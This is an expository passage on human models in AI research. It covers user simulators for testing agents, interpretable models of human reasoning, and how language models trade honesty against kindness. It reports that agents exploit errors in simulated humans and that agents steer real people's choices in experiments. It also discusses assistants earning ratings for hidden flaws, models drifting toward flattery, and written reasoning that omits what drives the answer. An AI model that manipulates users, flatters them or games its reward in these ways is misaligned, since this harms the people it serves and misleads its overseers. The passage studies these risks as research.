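A simulated user can sound natural and still make an agent's job too easy. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) gave one fixed agent, based on GPT-5.5, tasks that required using software tools and talking to a user. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users. When leading chatbots played the user, its success rate rose to between 82.4% and 84.4%. With two small models that had learned to predict text but not to be helpful, it fell by about 15 points. A company that tested its agent only with the leading chatbots would expect it to fail about one time in six, but with real users it would fail more than one time in three. Simulators built for the purpose came closer to the real rate but were still off by up to 10.3 points.

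Phan and colleagues built their simulator partly from a dataset in which chatbot users explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the previous reply. The simulator learned to produce a similar private thought before each message. They also trained it in 13 awkward habits found in the data, such as keeping a requirement secret, changing the requirements along the way and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine other simulators. This is encouraging because Suh and colleagues found that tests with unfamiliar simulators reproduced the pattern they saw with people, but these tests did not involve people.

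The private thoughts bring these simulators a little closer to cognitive models, because they add a stage between what the user reads and what she types. But people's reports of their own thoughts can be wrong, as the choice blindness experiments with swapped photographs show. The thoughts in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) are further removed from people, because a language model wrote them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read WildChat conversations and wrote down what each user was probably thinking, along with a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. The simulators then learned to produce such thoughts and ratings.

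The largest of these simulators wrote much more like real users than the same model did when it only followed instructions. It scored 0.85 instead of 0.51 on a measure of how closely the statistics of its language matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between its ratings and reference ratings that Gemini had guessed rose less, from 0.42 to 0.45. Naous and colleagues also report better agreement with ratings from real users.

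Replacing the separate judge with the simulated user's ratings during training cut computation by more than half and produced assistants of similar quality. But this gives up part of the appeal of assistance games, because the simulated thoughts in this method cover only what a user could notice, whereas the judge in the experiment by Suh and colleagues could see the user's hidden goal. An assistant could therefore again earn a high rating for work with a well-hidden flaw.

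Another way to make simulators realistic is to train them to pass as human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed a language model two replies to the same conversation, one from a real user and one from the simulator. It gave a score s from 1, if the real reply was clearly the human one, to 7, if it mistook the simulator's reply for the human one. The simulator's reward was

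(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 is there because, in early trials, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than real people's. With the cap, such exaggeration gets no extra reward.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply. In chatbot conversations, participants picked the simulator's reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a version without this training. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so even the capped simulator may have slightly exaggerated how human users write. In Reddit discussions, the trained simulator scored exactly 50%. A simulator that passes this test may still be a poor training partner, because its replies can look human without making the assistant's task as hard as a human would.

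All these simulators depend on records of real people, which are plentiful for chat but rare for other work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that very little public data shows how programmers talk to coding agents. Those conversations refer to code, error messages and unwritten conventions, so a simulator trained on ordinary chat would probably imitate programmers poorly.

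### Exploiting errors in the human model

A reinforcement learning agent learns whatever behaviour earns reward, and it can earn reward by exploiting mistakes in the simulated person as well as by serving that person well. Suppose the household robot practises with a simulated owner who always steps aside. It will learn to drive straight down the hallway, since that is quickest and never causes a collision in the simulation. A real owner carrying laundry may not see the robot and so may not step aside.

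Carroll and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent imitation network from the start never learned to cook well, because it could score points while the network did the work. They therefore trained the agent with a copy of itself first, then gradually replaced the copy with the imitation network. Even so, in one role in one kitchen, the finished agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

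Designers can make it harder for an agent to exploit errors in its human model in several ways. They can occasionally have the current agent play with real people and retrain the human model on those games, so that it covers the situations the agent creates. They can also train the agent with many human models, so that it can less easily exploit the quirks of any one. These models need not each be accurate as long as together they cover what people do. Building in psychological knowledge may also help, if it makes the model behave sensibly in situations that the data don't cover. Testing the agent with simulators not used in its training, as Suh and colleagues did, can reveal the problem before release, but only tests with people can show that it has been fixed.

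### Exploiting the people themselves

An accurate human model creates the opposite danger, because an agent can use it to find real people's weaknesses. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) demonstrated this in three simple games. For each game, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network to predict people's choices, trained a reinforcement learning agent to steer the simulated people, and then let the agent play with real people.

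In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the agent decided when each would give a reward. It had to make the same number of rewards available on both, so neither square was better overall. Even so, 70% of the 157 participants' choices were for the square the agent favoured. In an attention test, an agent that could only reorder the signals raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In an investment game, an agent that played for its own profit earned significantly more from people than one that acted at random.

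The agent's success depended partly on the quality of the human model it practised on. In the game with the squares, an agent that had practised on a standard learning algorithm pushed a simulated person towards its favoured square 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an agent that had practised on a model of people. The second agent's rate fell to 70% with real people, which shows the model's limits. Dezfouli and colleagues note that an agent may push people into situations unlike those in the data, where the model predicts poorly. Errors in the human model can therefore hinder manipulative agents as well as helpful ones.

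The method can help or harm people, depending on what the agent is rewarded for. In another version of the investment game, the researchers rewarded the agent for making both players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap between them. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where the lead researcher worked, called for proper governance to prevent misuse of such techniques. The experiments show that a program can find people's weaknesses without being told what they are, but they were short games for small sums, so they do not show that an agent could steer somebody's major decisions.

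In later experiments, which were closer to everyday use, researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendations and explanations when making decisions, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular answers. The participants were easy to influence and often noticed nothing odd. Language models that make decisions for people may have their own weaknesses. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) looks for these using two of the same kinds of game, the choice between two options and the investment game.

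Ordinary RLHF can reward manipulation even if nobody intends it, as in the hidden coffee stain example. In theory, an assistance game removes that reward, because the person's goal is fixed before the game begins and changing her behaviour or beliefs doesn't change what counts as success. In practice, a designer has to replace the true goal with something a computer can score, and an agent may learn to exploit the replacement. The theory also doesn't cover a person whose wishes change during the game. An assistant could then make its job easier by encouraging her to want something simpler.

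Tests can look for manipulation directly. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) argues that engineers should test the person and the AI system together, because an attack's success depends on how people respond to it. In its case study, an attack's effect depends on when it happens in a series of human decisions, so testing the AI system alone could miss that effect.

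Improving the human model is the main defence against an agent that exploits the model's errors, but it also helps an agent exploit people. A shopping assistant that accurately predicts when its user is tired could save decisions about expensive purchases for the next morning or raise them that evening. Which it learns to do depends on whether its reward counts what she still wants the next day or only what she buys.

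## Explaining decisions through models of human reasoning

Suppose the shopping assistant suggests an expensive lamp at ten in the evening and its user asks why. Researchers use the word "interpretability" for three kinds of answer. The first gives her the assistant's model of her in a form she can read, such as a rule that she says yes more often when tired. The second describes the assistant's behaviour in everyday terms, perhaps as waiting for a good moment to make an offer. The third states what the assistant computes, which might be her chance of buying multiplied by the shop's profit, for each hour of the day.

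Only the computation would show whether the assistant works for her or for the shop, because a considerate assistant could use the same model of her tiredness and also wait for a good moment. But she might get the computation as billions of numbers that she can't read. Having one kind of answer doesn't give her the others, so a study that tests one kind is weak evidence about the rest.

### A readable model of the person

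Someone who wants an AI to reason as she does, like many people in the survey by Keswani and colleagues, needs a model of her reasoning that she can check. Cousins and colleagues derive one from axioms, which are conditions that a person's choices would ideally meet. They consider someone who decides which of two patients should get a kidney, with some randomness:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
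- The probability that she picks A over C follows from the probabilities that she picks A over B and B over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be another patient against whom she would pick the first with exactly that probability. The proof needs this technical condition.
- The effect of changing two facts about a patient follows from the effects of changing each fact alone.

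Together these imply that her choices follow the formula

P(A over B) = σ( Σ (h_i(A_i) − h_i(B_i)) )

Here A_i and B_i are the two patients' values for fact *i*, such as two dependents and none. The editing rule h_i turns each value into points, the sum adds the differences in points across all facts, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. With a logistic curve, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to the edited facts. Cousins and colleagues also give a looser version of the last axiom, in which one or more facts can change the editing rules for the others. For example, she might care about a patient's life expectancy only if the patient has no children.

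Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every rule multiplies the value by a fixed weight. Suppose a decision maker gives 1 point for each decade of life gained and 2 points for each child. Patient A has two children and would gain one decade, for 5 points. Patient B has one child and would gain two decades, for 4 points. A logistic curve predicts that she picks A 73% of the time. If she instead gives 2 points for having any children at all, A gets 3 points and B gets 4, and the prediction falls to 27%.

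The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from two earlier studies. These people had made more than 300 usable choices on average, and the researchers used 70% of each person's choices for fitting and the rest for testing. They also programmed five simulated deciders with rules that people had described in interviews, and generated 1,000 choices from each. The table shows the average share of choices that each method predicted correctly.

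| Method | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The editing rules for one participant, P4, show that dependents and alcoholic drinks mattered most to P4 and past crimes hardly at all. Going from no dependents to one made much more difference than going from one to two, which is close to a threshold. Extra decades of life mattered only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression also identified which facts mattered most, but it missed the threshold and the interaction between dependents and extra years of life. P4 was unusually hard to predict, and the editing rules were right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for logistic regression.

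With people, then, the editing rules had almost no advantage in accuracy. Similar accuracy can't show which method describes a person's reasoning, because different processes can lead to the same choices. The first study also made the methods hard to tell apart. Each fact had only three possible values, such as zero, one or two dependents, so a threshold and a straight line differ only in where they place the middle value. Asking about a patient with six dependents would distinguish them better.

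The simulated deciders are a stronger test because the researchers know the rules they follow. One simulated decider gave a point for having dependents, a point for waiting more than six years and a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, then added random noise. The method recovered both thresholds, which were not visible in the logistic regression or the decision tree. This shows that the method can find such rules when they exist, but not that real people use them.

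Even here, a model can predict choices correctly but misdescribe how they are made. Another simulated decider first checks which patient has dependents, and considers years of life only if that doesn't settle the choice. The formula can match these choices by giving dependents so many points that nothing else can outweigh them. But it then represents the decider as adding up every factor, when the decider often stops after one check. Response times could help distinguish the two processes.

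The formula can't represent one of the simulated deciders at all. This decider counts how many facts favour each patient, as some people in the interviews did. Suppose three patients have these values, and higher is better:

| Patient | Dependents | Decades gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on two facts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Giving each patient a total score cannot produce this circle, which breaks the second axiom. This simulated decider was also the only one for whom the editing rules did not predict better than both logistic regression and the neural network. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate the axioms, and leave open whether an AI system should follow a person's actual process or an idealised one. They have not yet tested whether people understand the learned rules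 or recognise them as their own.

A faithful model of a person's reasoning explains an agent's decisions only if the agent uses that model to make them. If a hospital trained a neural network with rewards calculated from P4's points, the network might learn some other way to earn those rewards, as the Pong agent did when it relied on its opponent's paddle.

### Flowcharts of an agent's strategy

A designer can also start from an agent's behaviour and look for a description that people can use. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) tested such descriptions in a game where a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. Rewards and penalties are hidden at 12 points in the tree. Before the monkey moves, the player can reveal any of them for $1 each, so a good strategy, in the resource-rational sense, balances better information against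 the cost of looking.

The researchers treated each look as an action and everything the player had seen so far as the state. They calculated the best strategy for all of the more than 16 million states. The strategy was too long to read as a list, so they recorded 64 rounds played with it and gave these to a program called AI-Interpret. It describes each look by its answers to about 14,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the point is at the top of the tree. It then searches for a short rule that chooses the same looks and earns at least about 70% of the best strategy's reward. If it finds none, it discards the group of looks that is hardest to describe and tries again. The researchers turned the rules into plain-English flowcharts by hand.

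When a tree's largest rewards and penalties are at the top, the rule is to look only there until a 48 appears, then stop. The table compares the average scores of the best strategy and the flowchart's rule with the median scores of people who played with or without a flowchart.

| Where rewards vary most | Best strategy | Flowchart's rule | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
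| At the top | 40.0 | 39.2 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| At the bottom | 30.1 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Same everywhere | 9.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

The flowcharts raised people's scores significantly in two of the three games. The exception was the game with the largest rewards at the bottom, where people already tend to look first. In another experiment with 440 people, those with flowcharts scored higher than those who were told after each round whether their first move had been right.

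These experiments test readability more strictly than asking people whether an explanation seems clear, because participants had to carry out the instructions. However, the researchers paid the flowchart groups for following the flowchart and the comparison groups for their scores, so the experiments don't show how many people would choose to follow a flowchart. They also don't show that a reader could spot a mistake in the original strategy, since AI-Interpret may have discarded the behaviour that contained the mistake.

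A designer could remove this gap by running the flowchart's rule in place of the original strategy, which would make the explanation exactly true. This would lower the score by 2% in the first game, but by a quarter where rewards varied equally everywhere.

The same approach can describe how people plan. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) applies a related program to records of people planning in this kind of task and compares the strategies the program finds with those researchers had identified by hand.

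### Explanations shaped like human plans

*Mental Model Alignment*, a 2025 conference paper by Wan, Liu and colleagues, uses behaviour trees to describe game-playing agents. These are diagrams that break a task into steps and backup plans. A robot's tree might start with "carry the coffee to the sofa", split this into filling the cup and crossing the room, and add a branch for what to do if the kettle is empty. Wan and colleagues argue that people organise their plans this way, so the trees should be easy to follow.

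Their method starts with 100 short recordings of an agent playing a game. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the recordings, and the researchers then hide one step at a time. The step whose absence worsens the reconstruction most becomes a subgoal. Recordings that contain it form plan A, which the method splits into what happened before and after the subgoal. The other recordings form plan B. The method repeats this within each part, then removes branches as long as the tree still matches the recordings well enough.

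Ten people read explanations from this method and three others, answered questions about them and rated the mental effort involved. They answered 85% of the questions correctly with the new trees, compared with 75% for an earlier kind of behaviour tree, 70% for a decision tree and 65% for a neural network method. They also reported the least effort with the new trees. These results are promising, but the sample is very small and the paper reports no statistical test. The paper also claims that the method increases trust, which the study didn't measure.

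The study also didn't measure anybody's mental model. The subgoals are the steps a network needs for accurate reconstruction, and a person might name different ones. Participants may have done better just because the trees were shorter. The trees aren't exact descriptions of the agents either. In Boxing, the tree averaged 70.9 points and the original agent 74.8, while in Pong the tree scored 18.9 and the agent 17.9. Since the Pong tree outscored the agent, it must leave out some of the agent's mistakes, which a safety reviewer would want to see.

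Adding more explanations doesn't always help. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, found that people who saw two kinds of explanation together faced a disproportionate mental load. In some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. An explanation that answers one specific question may work better. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a virtual household agent that explains why it didn't do what someone expected. It shows how the world would have had to differ for it to do so. If the agent left a cup on the table, it might show the cup within reach. These explanations helped people without AI expertise understand the failures and what would have to change.

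### Honesty and kindness in language models

A friend has baked a terrible cake and asks how it tastes. Someone who answers "not amazing" is balancing honesty against kindness, and psychologists have a model of how people strike this balance. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted it to the answers of language models. The probability that a speaker chooses a phrase is proportional to exp(αU), where

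U = ω_inf × (information) + ω_soc × (kindness) + ω_pre × (impression)

The information in a phrase is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the speaker's true opinion. Its kindness is the rating the listener will infer on average, since people like to hear that their cake is good. The last term measures how well the phrase conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. The number φ describes this mix, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The three weights ω add up to 1, and α is the rationality parameter, usually written β.

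Suppose the cake deserves one star out of five. If the speaker says "terrible", the listener is 90% sure that the cake deserves one star and infers an average rating of 1.1. If the speaker says "not amazing", the listener is only 30% sure and infers an average of 2.5. Now suppose the speaker chooses between these two answers, with the impression term left out and α set to 3. A speaker who puts a weight of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness says "not amazing" 14% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, this rises to 77%. Working backwards from many such answers gives an estimate of the speaker's weights.

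Murthy and colleagues gave language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same kinds of story, with eight possible answers. Models that reasoned before answering projected more honesty than those that didn't, with φ about 0.2 higher. When the researchers told the models to make people feel good instead of informing them, all three families shifted towards the pattern the researchers had expected of a flatterer, with a lot of weight on seeming kind but little on information or on kindness itself. The instructions changed the models' answers much more than similar instructions had changed people's.

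The researchers also followed two small open models through training on human or AI feedback. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data. A developer could use measurements like these to notice early that a chatbot is starting to flatter users, before anyone knows what has changed inside it.

But the method is a form of reward inference applied to a language model instead of a person, and it has the same weakness. It will return weights for honesty and kindness even if the language model chooses its words in some other way. The fitted weights predicted new answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This only slightly supports using a model of human speech, because random weights are easy to beat. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the goals in such a model may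 not be the ones that best describe a language model. They didn't test whether the weights help people predict what a language model will say.

### Written reasoning and what causes the answer

A language model can describe its reasoning in words, which is easier to read than any set of weights. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used this ability to look for explanations that Centaur lacks. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters thousands of choices between gambles. For each one, it wrote out some reasoning and then predicted what share of people would choose option B. Its main reward was

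1 − |predicted share − actual share|

If 71% of people chose B and the model predicted 60%, it received a reward of 0.89. The model wrote 12 answers to each problem, and training increased the probability of those whose reward was above the average of the 12. The model also received a small extra reward for putting its reasoning before its prediction. No reward depended directly on the content of the reasoning, so training could improve it only through the predictions that followed.

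The typical error on new problems fell from 26 percentage points to 12. Two versions of the model that learned to predict without reasoning did about equally well. The most common topics in the reasoning after training were the average payoff of each gamble and people's dislike of risk. Twenty students and researchers judged this reasoning more reasonable than the reasoning from before training in 61.5% of cases.

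Such reasoning could still have no effect on the prediction. To check, Zhu and colleagues removed the final answer from each model's text, gave the remaining reasoning to the other model and asked it for a prediction. The table shows the typical errors in percentage points.

| Reasoning used | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 26 | 12 |
| The other model's | 15 | 26 |

The untrained model became much more accurate when given the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model lost its whole advantage when given the untrained model's reasoning, so the text does affect the prediction. But the researchers removed only the formatted answer at the end, and the reasoning often works towards an estimate before that point. If it includes the conclusion that most people will probably choose B, the second model can copy that conclusion without using the reasons. A stricter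 test would delete every conclusion, or reverse a single reason and check whether the prediction changes in the expected direction.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the stated reasons are incomplete. In one, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with invented choices that followed a single rule: favour the gamble with fewer possible outcomes. For example, when one gamble had one outcome and the other had two, two thirds of the invented people chose the first, whatever the payoffs. The model learned to predict these choices to within about 3 percentage points, yet complexity rose only to about sixth place among the reasons it mentioned. Another language model counted the reasons and may have put some mentions of simplicity in other categories, but a reader of the text would still have had trouble guessing that the choices followed a single rule.

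In another experiment, the invented people always chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. The model soon focused on average payoffs in its reasoning, but it still sometimes mentioned a dislike of risk, which these people didn't have. It had instructions to think like a psychologist, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that it kept listing the reasons a psychologist would give.

Good predictions also didn't guarantee useful explanations. When the researchers prompted the two versions trained without reasoning for explanations, those explanations didn't improve the untrained model's predictions at all. A smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, predicted far worse when trained to reason first than when trained to predict directly, and its reasoning lacked the comparison of average payoffs. Zhu and colleagues think that this kind of training mostly brings out theories already present in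 the text a model learned from, so it would probably not have discovered prospect theory before Kahneman and Tversky did.

Even a complete account of the model's reasoning would explain only how the model predicts people's choices. People may have made those choices in a different way, perhaps by glancing at the largest prize. To use the model's written reasoning as a theory of human choice, researchers would have to test it on people, for instance by checking whether their response times fit the steps it describes.

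Designers could try to improve explanations by rewarding the ones people like. In *Learning to Explain*, Ji (2025) trained game-playing agents both to play well and to give explanations that matched human annotations. In user studies, the explanations were closer to human ones than those from earlier methods, and the agents played better than versions without explanations. But matching human annotations isn't evidence that an explanation is true. A driving agent could learn to highlight the traffic light because people expect it to, even when it is braking for the car in front. Zhu and colleagues' model had less incentive to invent acceptable reasons, because its reward depended on the prediction.

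Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text don't rely on what the model writes, so they could in principle reveal a rule the model uses but never mentions, such as a preference for fewer outcomes. But a translation, like the model's own explanation, can be fluent and wrong, and readers can't detect the error any more easily.

Models trained on invented people could help test these translations too. Researchers would know which rule a model had learned, so they could check whether the translation includes it. They could then alter the internal activity that supposedly represents the number of outcomes and see whether the predictions change as they should under that rule.
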